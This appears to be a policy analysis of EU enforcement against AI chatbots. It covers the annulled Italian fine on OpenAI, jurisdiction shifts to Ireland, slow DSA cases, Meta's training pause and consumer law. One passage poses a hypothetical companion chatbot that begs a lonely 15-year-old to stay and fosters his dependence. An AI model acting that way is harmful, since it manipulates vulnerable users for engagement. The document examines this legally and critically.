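No other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Its author recalls an official from another authority saying, shortly after the Italian fine, that their own decision was ready and would appear imminently. It never did. (Italy's was not the only GDPR fine on generative AI, since the Garante also fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika in 2025.)

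It is unclear from the timing whether OpenAI went to Ireland to escape the Italian regulator. It incorporated the Irish company six days before the Italian block, so the incorporation can't have been a response to the block. OpenAI also told European users in December 2023, a month before the formal charges, that the Irish company would take over their service on 15 February. But the Italian investigation had been open for nine months by then, and OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew how having a lead authority would affect it.

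OpenAI also had a reason other than leniency to want a single regulator. It told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had to answer questions from many authorities at once. The dates are consistent with either an ordinary expansion or a well-timed legal move, and the court that later heard the case made no finding on intent, as PPC Land (2026) points out.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

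On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The court upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was no longer competent. It did not examine the other nine, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

The GDPR doesn't explain what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case, so the court turned to the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). The opinion says the lead role can pass to another authority until there is a final decision. If a company from outside Europe sets up its main or only establishment in an EU country while a case is open, "every pending proceeding" goes to that country's authority. The opinion isn't binding law, but the court treated it as authoritative guidance. The Garante made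 its final decision too late, nearly nine months after Ireland became the lead authority.

The Garante had argued that the opinion covered only continuing infringements, such as a model that keeps making false statements about people. By contrast, OpenAI had 72 hours to report the leak, and the infringement was complete once it missed that deadline. The Garante relied on a paragraph of the opinion stating that the questions "mainly relate to" infringements that last or recur. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". In its view, the EDPB was just explaining that a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long infringement than a short one.

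The court also thought the Garante's distinction would be unworkable, because an authority would have to settle part of the merits before it knew whether it had jurisdiction. The Garante's own decision gives this some support. It classed the lack of age checks as an infringement completed on launch day, but when assessing gravity it described this breach and two others as lasting from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023. Another authority could reasonably have called the lack of age checks a continuing infringement and sent the case to the Irish regulator.

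The Garante's other main argument was that an offence should be governed by the law in force when it was committed. The court answered that only the facts had changed, not the law, because OpenAI now had an establishment. It added that other authorities had handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland, and found that none of the exceptions to the one-stop-shop applied. Those exceptions cover purely local cases, urgent measures, and cases the lead authority declines to handle.

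The ruling does not make the 2023 block unlawful. Under the EDPB's opinion, anything an authority did while it was competent remains valid, and the new lead authority can use the evidence the earlier one gathered.

When PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* appeared in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal the annulment of its fine to Italy's highest court. As of 21 November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ended with the annulment and listed no appeal.

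### Can anyone still act on the launch period?

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead authority has competence because the company is established in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. Its deadline for reporting the leak passed on 23 March 2023, the day before its Irish company was created. If Ireland has no power over conduct from that period, and no other authority may act because Ireland is now in the lead, then no authority can punish that conduct.

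| When the conduct happened | Who decides, for the Garante | Who decides, for the Court of Rome | Who can act if Christakis and Monga are right about Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished before the Irish office, with a final decision before it too | Italy | Italy | Italy |
| Finished before the Irish office, with the case still open | Italy | Ireland | Perhaps nobody |
| Started before the Irish office and still going on | Ireland | Ireland | Ireland |
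| Started after the Irish office | Ireland | Ireland | Ireland |

The wording of the GDPR supports the critics. The lead authority is responsible for "cross-border processing", and both parts of that term's definition require an establishment in the EU. OpenAI had none at launch, so there is a good argument that its processing was not yet cross-border in the legal sense, although it affected people in every member state. If so, the GDPR did not give Ireland lead authority over that processing, and an EDPB opinion can't do so either.

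The ruling also has good arguments in its favour. The EDPB's opinion says that a transferred case "will continue" under the new lead authority, which would make no sense if that authority could not decide it. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), therefore expects the alleged breaches to end up with Ireland. A cut-off at the final decision is easy to apply, since everyone can see whether an authority has made one. Italy also still takes part in the Irish case and can object to a draft decision it finds too lenient.

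The new lead authority can also enforce its decision more easily, because the company has an office on its territory. The EDPB gave this as one of its reasons for the rule. A fine against a company with no staff or assets in Europe may be very hard to collect.

Even if the critics are right about Ireland's powers, the gap may not be permanent. Under the GDPR, an authority that refers a case to the lead authority can handle it itself if the lead authority declines it. So the Irish authority could decline to handle the old breaches, which would give the Garante a new basis for acting. The EDPB can settle some disputes between authorities about competence, and Christakis and Monga suggest that a court could refer the underlying question to the Court of Justice. All of these routes take time, and someone has to start them.

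How much this matters for safety depends on whether the conduct has stopped. Ireland can clearly act on anything ChatGPT still does, including making false statements about people like the teacher in the earlier example. The Garante addressed the missing age checks by making OpenAI add an age gate within a month, although children had already used the service for four months. National authorities keep their urgent powers under Article 66 when there is a lead authority, but measures taken under them can last no longer than three months.

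So the ruling mostly puts punishment for the launch in doubt. A company has less reason to add age checks before a launch if it can add them afterwards and expect to avoid a fine. Users and regulators are also least familiar with a new chatbot at launch.

### DeepSeek and its dozen investigations

DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, has no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga count a dozen European authorities investigating it in parallel, and Italy has banned the service. Without a lead authority, each regulator can protect only the people in its own country and has to deal with a company in China.

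The Berlin data protection authority worked around part of this problem by using a second law, the DSA, to reach companies that do have offices in Europe. In June 2025, it concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA. The two companies then had to consider removing it from their app stores.

If DeepSeek set up an office in Dublin and had it recognised one month before the first of these authorities issued a fine, all the pending cases would move to Ireland under the Court of Rome's ruling. If Christakis and Monga are right, this would end the cases about conduct that had already stopped, such as a failure to publish a privacy notice that DeepSeek had since corrected. If the defenders are right, one authority would take over all the cases and could collect a fine from the Irish office.

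Both sides agree about the data transfers to China. If the transfers were still happening, Ireland could stop them, and an order against a company with a Dublin office would probably be more effective than a dozen against a company without one.

DeepSeek would struggle to gain a lead authority in Ireland by opening an empty office there. Appointing a legal representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires of many foreign companies, does not trigger the one-stop-shop. In its 2019 opinion, the EDPB mentions the risk of forum shopping and "forum hopping" and tells authorities to check that an establishment is real and has a lasting purpose. The Irish regulator would also have to establish who decides how DeepSeek uses personal data. If the head office in China still made those decisions, the 2024 opinion suggests that DeepSeek would have no lead authority.

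A real office with real authority would pass these checks even if the company had opened it to escape fines, so the rules are better at stopping sham moves than real ones timed to avoid fines. The ruling also favors regulators that act quickly, because a regulator's fine stands if it reaches its final decision before recognition. A regulator that takes extra care over its evidence may lose the whole case, and a company that expects to open an office soon has a reason to answer questions slowly.

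### Ireland's record

Ireland's data protection authority is the lead regulator for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and now OpenAI, so its record matters more than any other. By mid-2024, it had imposed about €2.8 billion in GDPR fines, the highest total in Europe, according to European Commission figures cited by PPC Land. In 2025, it imposed €531 million of the €1.15 billion in fines across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Nearly all of the Irish total came from a single decision about TikTok's transfers of data to China.

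In 2025, noyb, a critic of Irish enforcement, said that companies had paid only 0.6% of the fines Ireland had announced. Companies were appealing against billions of euros of those fines, so the low figure reflects slow courts at least as much as any leniency by the Irish regulator.

Between 2018 and 2023, 1.3% of GDPR cases across the European Economic Area led to a fine. This figure is hard to interpret because many complaints are minor or end when the company fixes the problem.

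Two large Irish cases show more clearly where the time goes:

- **WhatsApp.** Ireland opened its inquiry in December 2018 and sent other authorities a draft decision two years later, proposing a fine of €30–50 million. Several of them objected, and the EDPB ordered Ireland to increase the fine. The final decision of August 2021 set it at €225 million.
- **TikTok.** Ireland opened its inquiry into the data transfers in September 2021 and sent out a draft in February 2025. Nobody objected, and the final decision followed about two months later.

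In the WhatsApp case, the dispute between authorities took eight months and made the fine at least four and a half times as large. In the TikTok case, Ireland's own investigation took nearly all the time. Two cases can't show what is typical, but they suggest that sharing a decision with other authorities isn't always the main cause of delay and can correct a lenient draft decision.

A third case went much worse. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed a complaint about Meta's use of personal data. The EDPB later told Ireland to investigate further. Ireland challenged that instruction in court and lost in January 2025, almost seven years after the complaint.

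In 2025, Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as one of its three data protection commissioners. The appointment added to doubts about the authority's independence, although her time at Meta doesn't show how she will decide cases.

In September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers five years of supervising AI products and records a sharp rise in its contacts with companies. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) of 4 December, the Commission said it had been talking to several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models. Such discussions can change a product quickly, but unlike a formal decision, they don't settle what the law requires.

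The Data Protection Commission's workload is also growing. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that people now write their submissions with AI and that the commissioners have asked for "something short and to the point".

Companies could also find a slow regulator elsewhere. In 2025, Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases and issued two fines, worth €47,000 in total. The authority attributed this to a paper-based procedure and a shortage of legal specialists. If a company based itself in Lisbon for good business reasons, its users might get weak protection even though the company wasn't forum shopping.

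### New deadlines for cross-border cases

At the end of 2025, the EU adopted a regulation on procedure in cross-border GDPR cases, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which will apply from April 2027. It makes four main changes:

- The lead authority must normally produce a draft decision within 15 months. In complex cases it can take up to 12 months more.
- Simple cases can follow a shorter procedure with a 12-month deadline.
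- The lead authority must send the other authorities a summary of the key issues early on, so that they can disagree before it has finished its investigation.
- All authorities will apply the same rules on which complaints are admissible, and they can close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object.

Ireland's WhatsApp draft took 24 months and would have met the longest deadline, 27 months, but its TikTok draft would have missed it by more than a year. Early summaries may help most in cases like WhatsApp's, where the other authorities disagreed with Ireland about how serious the breach was but could object only once they received a draft.

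PPC Land reports that critics warned during the negotiations that the reform would add about ten types of procedure and slow cases down further. Authorities with too few staff may also struggle to meet the deadlines. A deadline does not help with the launch period if the lead authority has no power to decide the case.

### How the DSA avoids a change of regulator

The Commission alone enforces the DSA's extra duties for very large services, so such a service can't change its enforcer by moving its headquarters. If the Commission were investigating ChatGPT's risk assessment and OpenAI moved from Dublin to Lisbon, the Commission would keep the case.

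The DSA's general duties leave more room for choice. A company from outside the EU can influence which national coordinator takes its case by choosing where to appoint its legal representative. If it appoints none, every national coordinator can act. Many large services are based in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator gets much of the work. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight spring 2025* (2025) found that, one year after the DSA took full effect, the Irish coordinator was working through around 400 complaints.

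Tech Policy Press notes that central enforcement can be more consistent and efficient, while national authorities can respond better to local conditions. Central enforcement also removes a check that exists under the GDPR, where other authorities could force Ireland to raise WhatsApp's fine. National coordinators can't outvote the Commission if it is too lenient with a very large service.

The comparison shows that the possible launch-period gap comes from how the GDPR divides power among its own enforcers. If one body had enforced the GDPR for the whole EU, OpenAI's move to Ireland would not have affected the case. Having fewer digital laws would have made no difference, because the EU had not yet adopted the AI Act when ChatGPT launched, and the DSA's duties for search engines and platforms did not yet apply to ChatGPT. The Rome ruling is therefore good evidence that the one-stop-shop can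 fail, but not that the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act interfere with one another. A short amendment to the GDPR could let an authority keep a case about conduct that ended before the company had an EU establishment.

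## Delay and inaction by companies and regulators

Even when everyone knows which authority is in charge, that authority may hesitate to act, and a company may hesitate to launch. Such hesitation counts as defensive paralysis only if it results from uncertainty about which rules apply or who should act. Staff shortages and political pressure can also slow an authority, and a company may delay a launch for two other reasons:

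- Intended caution: the GDPR requires a company to assess high-risk uses of personal data before they start, so a company that waits for its assessment is simply obeying the law.
- Commercial tactics: a company may hold a product back because it isn't ready, or because it hopes that disappointed customers will complain to lawmakers.

One way to identify the cause of a delay is to look at what changed when it ended. If a company releases the same product as soon as someone clarifies the law, uncertainty probably caused the delay. If the company had to fix the product first, the law worked as intended. Overlap is to blame only if the uncertainty came from several laws together rather than from one unclear law.

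### Meta pauses training on Europeans' posts

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead authority, that it planned to train its language model on European adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The commission found several problems with the plan, and Meta announced a pause on 14 June.

The two sides described the pause differently. In The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024), Meta said the Data Protection Commission had asked for the delay on behalf of its European counterparts. Meta was "disappointed" because it had informed them in March and had already acted on their feedback. The commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) instead welcomed Meta's "decision" to pause. Either way, Meta was responding to specific concerns from its lead authority rather than guessing at what a regulator might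 think.

The law was unclear all the same. On 4 September, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a formal opinion and told it that national authorities had "no harmonised position" on how the GDPR applies to AI models. ChatGPT had been public for 21 months by then. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December, dealt with three issues:

- Does a trained model contain personal data? Often it does. A company can call its model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of getting them through ordinary prompts, is insignificant.
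- Can a company rely on legitimate interests to train or run a model? It can if it meets the GDPR's usual conditions for that basis. Authorities should consider whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data, and extra safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favour.
- What happens if the company trained the model unlawfully? If the model is truly anonymous afterwards, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. If it still contains personal data, authorities must judge the consequences case by case. Another company that deploys the model should check how its developer trained it.

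The EDPB had therefore given national authorities a common set of questions but left them to answer them for each company. Its opinion addressed general questions and did not rule on Meta's plan, but Meta wrote in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that the opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations".

Meta also changed the plan before going ahead. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta gave users clearer notices and more warning, and made its objection form easier to use. It also removed identifying details from the training data, filtered the data and the model's outputs, and updated its risk assessments. Training began on 27 May 2025, and the DPC required a report in October 2025 on how well these safeguards worked.

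Cross-Border Data Forum considers the final conditions very different from Meta's original proposal, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that the original was lawful all along. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Meta still used adults' public posts unless they objected, but a better objection form matters a lot when nobody can undo the training. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that later objections affect only future training, because developers can't remove the influence of data a model has already learned from.

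Users still could not object to training on what they typed to Meta's chatbot, and an objection did not cover photos of them that other people had posted. In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) doubted that Meta needed all public content regardless of its relevance or sensitivity.

How much of this delay was defensive paralysis? The pause lasted 347 days:

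| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June to 4 September 2024 | 82 | The Irish authority and Meta discussed the plan |
| 4 September to 17 December 2024 | 104 | The EDPB prepared its opinion |
| 17 December 2024 to 27 May 2025 | 161 | Meta revised the plan, authorities reviewed it and users received notice |

Uncertainty about the law best explains the middle period, which was 30% of the pause. Nearly half of the pause came after the opinion, while Meta was making changes that the authorities wanted. That part looks more like the caution the GDPR is meant to produce than a delay caused by legal uncertainty.

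The pause arose from a dispute about the GDPR, not from overlap between laws, since the AI Act's duties for model providers did not apply until August 2025. A single European data protection authority might have saved some of the 104 days because it would not have needed to ask other authorities for a common position.

The pause benefited users' privacy, but its drawbacks are harder to judge. In June 2024, Meta said that without European data it could offer only a "second-rate experience" and couldn't launch its Meta AI chatbot in Europe, as The Decoder reported. Yet Meta launched the chatbot there in March 2025, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts, so the missing data didn't make a launch impossible. A model trained on little Maltese or Slovene text may be worse at interpreting what a person in distress writes in those languages. That would make it less safe, but nobody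 can tell from the pause by how much.

### X goes ahead and ends up in court

X did not wait, and in August 2024 the Irish authority made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop it from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. X gave the court a formal undertaking to suspend the processing. It made the undertaking permanent in September, and the case ended. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used these powers over AI.

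The undertaking covered only posts that X had used between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The court never decided whether training on such posts was lawful, and the Irish authority opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025.

The dispute over X's model involved only the GDPR. X trained the model while the law was unclear, and the Irish authority went to court before it asked the EDPB for an opinion, so neither put off acting to protect itself. Users gained some control over their posts within about a month. X's users got less warning than Meta's, so a company that pauses to talk to its regulator can protect people better than one that presses ahead.

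### Products that reached Europe late

Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023 but postponed the launch after the Irish data protection authority said it had not seen an impact assessment. Bard launched a month later as a slightly safer product, with clearer information and more controls for users. The GDPR was again the only law in dispute.

In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest "gatekeeper" platforms. Apple argued that the DMA's requirement to make its products work with rivals' products could weaken users' privacy and security. iPhone users in the EU had to wait until spring 2025, but Mac users there could use the features in American English from October 2024. The GDPR and the AI Act applied to both devices, but the DMA's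 gatekeeper rules covered the iPhone's operating system and not the Mac's.

This comparison suggests that the DMA, or Apple's dispute with the Commission over it, caused the iPhone delay. It doesn't show whether Apple was protecting users or pressuring the Commission. The delay protected users if the security danger was real; otherwise, they lost some convenience but probably little safety.

In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. This comes closer to defensive paralysis, but Meta's specific complaint was about training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Meta was campaigning for simpler rules at the time, so the decision could also have been a tactic.

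Meta has blamed regulatory overlap more directly. In its response to the EDPB's draft guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, it argued that the EDPB was extending data protection into content regulation, creating complexity that "undermines both safety and user experience". According to minutes from the EDPS (2026), Meta repeated the complaint in April 2026 and specifically criticized the EDPB's reading of Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts purely automated decisions with serious effects on people.

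The concern is reasonable, since a platform can't have a person check every post, and a strict reading of Article 22 could discourage it from removing dangerous content automatically. But Meta was predicting harm, not reporting a safety feature it had withdrawn, and it has an obvious interest in looser rules.

Studies that count products depend less on what companies say. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. This is strong evidence that regulation can reduce what reaches the market. However, the study covers only one law, and some of the lost apps may have been unsafe or hardly used.

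To measure the effect of overlap, researchers would need to compare the European launch dates of similar products covered by different numbers of laws, as the iPhone and the Mac were. Asking companies how many launches they have delayed would be easier but less reliable, because those that want lighter regulation have a reason to exaggerate. The cases above show that a single law can cause delays, but there are too few of them to show how common delays are or how often several laws together cause them.

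### How long DSA cases take

Regulators can also be slow. The European Commission publishes a dated list of its actions against very large services under the DSA. The main cases that have reached a result or run for over a year are below, with open cases counted up to 5 December 2026. The Commission sometimes splits one investigation into several parts that finish at different times.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Result | Time since opening |
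|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, rewards for watching videos | 22 April 2024 | None | Feature withdrawn, 5 August 2024 | 3½ months |
| AliExpress, commitments | 14 March 2024 | None needed | Binding commitments, 18 June 2025 | 15 months |
| Temu, illegal products | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| TikTok, advertising records | 19 February 2024 | 15 May 2025 | Binding commitments, 5 December 2025 | 21½ months |
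| X, transparency | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 23½ months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, reporting and appeals | 30 April 2024 | 24 October 2025 | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 | 31 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | 30 April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | Open | 31 months |
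| Meta, children under 13 | 16 May 2024 | 29 April 2026 | Open | 30½ months |
| TikTok, "For You" feed | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 | Open | 33½ months |
| TikTok, elections | 17 December 2024 | None | Open | 23½ months |
| Pornhub, XNXX and Stripchat, minors | 27 May 2025 | 26 March 2026 | Open | 18 months |

The median time to a result is 21½ months, and the longest is 31. In 2026 the Commission also opened cases against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com, and one against X that covers Grok. It has not yet opened one against ChatGPT.

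Months can pass after a fine before the Commission sets a deadline for changes. The notice reproduced in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* gave AliExpress three months after its fine to submit an action plan. The European Board for Digital Services then has a month to comment, and the Commission has another month to decide and set a deadline for the changes. AliExpress may therefore have no deadline for fixing its service until 33 months after the case began. The Commission accepted Temu's plan five months after its fine and X's plan seven months after its fine.

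The European Commission's case against TikTok shows why the delay matters. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, describes how TikTok recommends ever more videos about sadness, isolation or body image to users who watch them. A girl who was 13 when the Commission opened the case would have been at least 15 by that date. TikTok can still contest the finding, and it doesn't have to change the feed in the meantime.

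The other finding concerns Meta's advertising. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram were seen billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely the same through the company's first four yearly risk assessments.

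If the Commission confirms these findings, it will have acted too late for many of the people harmed, despite having had the power to act throughout. Overlapping regulation is unlikely to have caused the delay, because no other authority enforces the DSA's risk duties and the Commission had no reason to be unsure who should act first. The Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators gave it more evidence by passing on complaints about the scams.

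Some of the delay comes from required procedures. A company has the right to see the Commission's evidence and reply, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services. These steps protect companies from mistakes, and they would take just as long if the DSA were the EU's only digital law.

### Much guidance on AI, few decisions

Data protection authorities have been much more willing to explain how the GDPR applies to AI than to rule that a company broke it. Between 2024 and 2026, the EDPB alone issued a taskforce report on ChatGPT, Opinion 28/2024, and guidelines on web scraping and the DSA.

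The only formal decisions have been Italy's fines on OpenAI (since annulled) and on the company behind Replika, and its ban on DeepSeek. The other investigations of ChatGPT's launch have produced no published decision.

Guidance is easier to produce than a decision because an authority can write it without proving what one company did, and companies rarely challenge it in court. A decision needs evidence that survives an appeal, which has become harder to produce. Cross-Border Data Forum notes that a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million GDPR fine within days of the ruling on OpenAI. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but held that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Other authorities may now take longer over their decisions to avoid the same outcome.

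This caution has little to do with overlap, since both annulments concerned only the GDPR. Amazon's fine was annulled because of how the authority had set it, and the Court of Rome annulled OpenAI's because competence over the case had passed from Italy's authority to Ireland's. There is better evidence that overlap has slowed guidance, since the EDPB and the Commission have had to agree on how the AI Act fits with the GDPR, and their joint guidelines are many months late. But no authority in these cases publicly said it was leaving an AI risk alone because another law covered it.

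### Staff shortages and American pressure

The Commission had to build its DSA team while it was already investigating. In 2024 it hired 51 people, sent about 100 requests for information and opened nine formal proceedings, according to Euronews (2025). Very large services pay a yearly fee for this supervision, and Meta, TikTok and Google had brought five court cases over the fees by March 2025.

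The Commission's output rose as its new staff settled in, as would be expected if a lack of staff had been holding it back. It issued preliminary findings on one day in 2024, four days in 2025 and seven in 2026. In June 2026, an EU official promised enforcement actions every month, according to *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions* (Newman and Brandstätter, 2026). The increase could also have a simpler explanation, since investigations take about two years and many began in 2024.

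Pressure from the United States grew over the same period. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025, soon after the Commission fined X, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer threatened retaliation over the DSA and the DMA. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American lawmakers then urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into both laws. *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (Hallam, 2026) reported that Trump announced one on 24 July 2026, a day after Google lost a case under the DMA.

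By October, the United States was refusing to lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) quoted. The demand did not include the DSA, but officials who want a trade deal may not treat the two laws separately.

The Commission has still acted against American companies despite the pressure. After Trump's announcement, it designated ChatGPT and issued its findings on Meta's scam advertisements. But X is the only American company it has fined under the DSA, and X paid the smallest of the three fines. The Commission fined Temu and AliExpress, which have Chinese owners, a total of €750 million, while Meta's first case ended in commitments.

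That pattern is consistent with the Commission treating American companies leniently, but also with differences between the cases, since X's fine concerned transparency and the other two concerned dangerous or illegal products. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists misleading "blue checkmarks" and an unreliable advertising archive among X's breaches. Three fines are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Political pressure remains a plausible reason for mild penalties, but it can't explain most of the delay, because many of the slow cases were under way before the threats began.

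### Faster changes without a fine

Some people think that counting fines misses the point because regulators often change products without them. Cross-Border Data Forum, although critical of the lack of decisions, gives the Irish authority credit for what it achieved with Meta and X. The quickest results in Europe support this view:

- OpenAI added an age gate and a way to object to training within a month of Italy's order against ChatGPT.
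- X gave its undertaking the same month that the Irish authority went to court.
- TikTok suspended its Lite rewards two days after the Commission said it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders during an investigation. It later promised to withdraw them permanently, which Cullen International (2024) lists as the end of that case.

In each of these cases, though, an authority had stopped the company or was trying to, so delay hurt the company. In the best example of a negotiated change, Meta's training pause, 14 months passed between the company's first notice and the start of training. But Meta held off training for most of that time, so the delay protected users.

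A company under an ordinary DSA investigation can usually leave its product unchanged while it argues its case. Under Meta's commitments of November 2026, users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). However, the European Commission gave Meta four more months to make the change (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), so users will have waited almost three years from the start of the case.

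The Commission can use interim measures only when the case is urgent, users risk serious damage and there is early evidence of a breach. Suspending a new rewards scheme is also much easier than switching off the feed on which all of TikTok depends. For a chatbot, this is a reason to act when a company launches a risky feature, before millions of people rely on it.

Negotiated changes also bind only one company. X's promise left unclear whether other developers could train on public posts. Fines set clearer precedents, but Tech Policy Press doubts that they change product design by themselves and puts Meta's revenue at $650 million a day. The DSA's maximum fine of 6% of yearly turnover would still cost Meta about 22 days' revenue. A company is more likely to agree to changes if it believes the regulator would otherwise impose a fine of that size, but the Commission has not yet fined Meta under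 the DSA.

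## Consumer and product liability law as a fallback

When the specialised authorities are slow, or a chatbot doesn't fit the categories in their laws, people have to fall back on general rules that apply regardless of a service's category. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act "narrow by design", because each deals with particular technologies, companies or markets. Consumer law applies to any business that deals with consumers, and product liability law applies to almost any product.

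A companion chatbot is a harder test of liability law than the fasting plan. Suppose a 15-year-old boy whose parents are divorcing starts talking to one every night. The app is free for a week and then costs €10 a month. The chatbot remembers what he tells it and says it missed him. When he tries to leave, it begs him to stay and says nobody else understands him. After four months, he has stopped seeing his friends and sleeps three hours a night. The app has 3 million users in the EU. Its maker rents the underlying model from another company and has no European office.

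Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that dependence can grow over weeks or months of messages that each look harmless. A filter for dangerous answers would therefore miss the problem.

### The tests for unfair practices

The main consumer law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It contains four tests, and a practice that fails any of them is illegal:

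- **Blacklist.** An annex lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness.
- **Misleading practices (Articles 6 and 7).** A business may not deceive consumers about a product, including its benefits and risks, or leave out important information that they need for an informed decision.
- **Aggressive practices (Articles 8 and 9).** A business may not use harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs consumers' freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.
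- **General clause (Article 5).** Any other practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour.

A misleading or aggressive practice must also be likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. If a company could foresee that a practice would affect only a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the authority considers the average member of that group instead. The authority doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company meant harm.

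If the app's maker advertises it as good for teenagers' mental health, the case is fairly easy, because the authority can demand evidence for the claim and treat it as misleading if the company has none.

The begging is harder to classify. Renewing a subscription is clearly a transactional decision, and the company has some power over a boy who has confided in its product for months. But its lawyers would argue that a sad goodbye isn't pressure. Under Article 9, authorities must also consider whether a company exploited a serious misfortune of which it was "aware". The chatbot has stored the boy's messages about the divorce, but perhaps no employee has read them, and it isn't obvious that storing them counts as awareness. The best evidence would be the company's own experiments. If it tested ten goodbye messages and kept the one that delayed users longest, it would struggle to argue that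 the effect was unintended.

If the app were free, the authority would have to treat the boy's continued use as the transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that interpretation of the directive has already moved in this direction. But the directive still protects consumers' economic interests, so an authority can ban the begging because it keeps the boy paying or using the app, but not simply because he has stopped sleeping.

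### Who can go to court

The boy's parents don't have to wait for an authority to act. Under the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, each member state designates "qualified entities", mostly consumer organisations, that can sue on behalf of a group of consumers. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be non-profit and independent, and must have worked publicly to protect consumers for at least a year.

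These organisations can ask a court for injunctions and redress. An injunction stops the practice, and the organisation can get one without finding individual victims or proving that the company was careless. Redress means compensation or refunds, and national law determines whether consumers must opt in to the claim. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR, the DSA, the AI Act and product liability law as well as consumer law, so an organisation can sue over whichever breach is easiest to prove.

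### What each law requires in the boy's case

Several laws could apply to the chatbot's behaviour. The DMA High Level Group, a forum of EU digital regulators, lists five that aim to prevent manipulative design in its *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*: the DSA, the AI Act, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the GDPR and the DMA. The DMA binds only gatekeepers, so it doesn't apply to this app.

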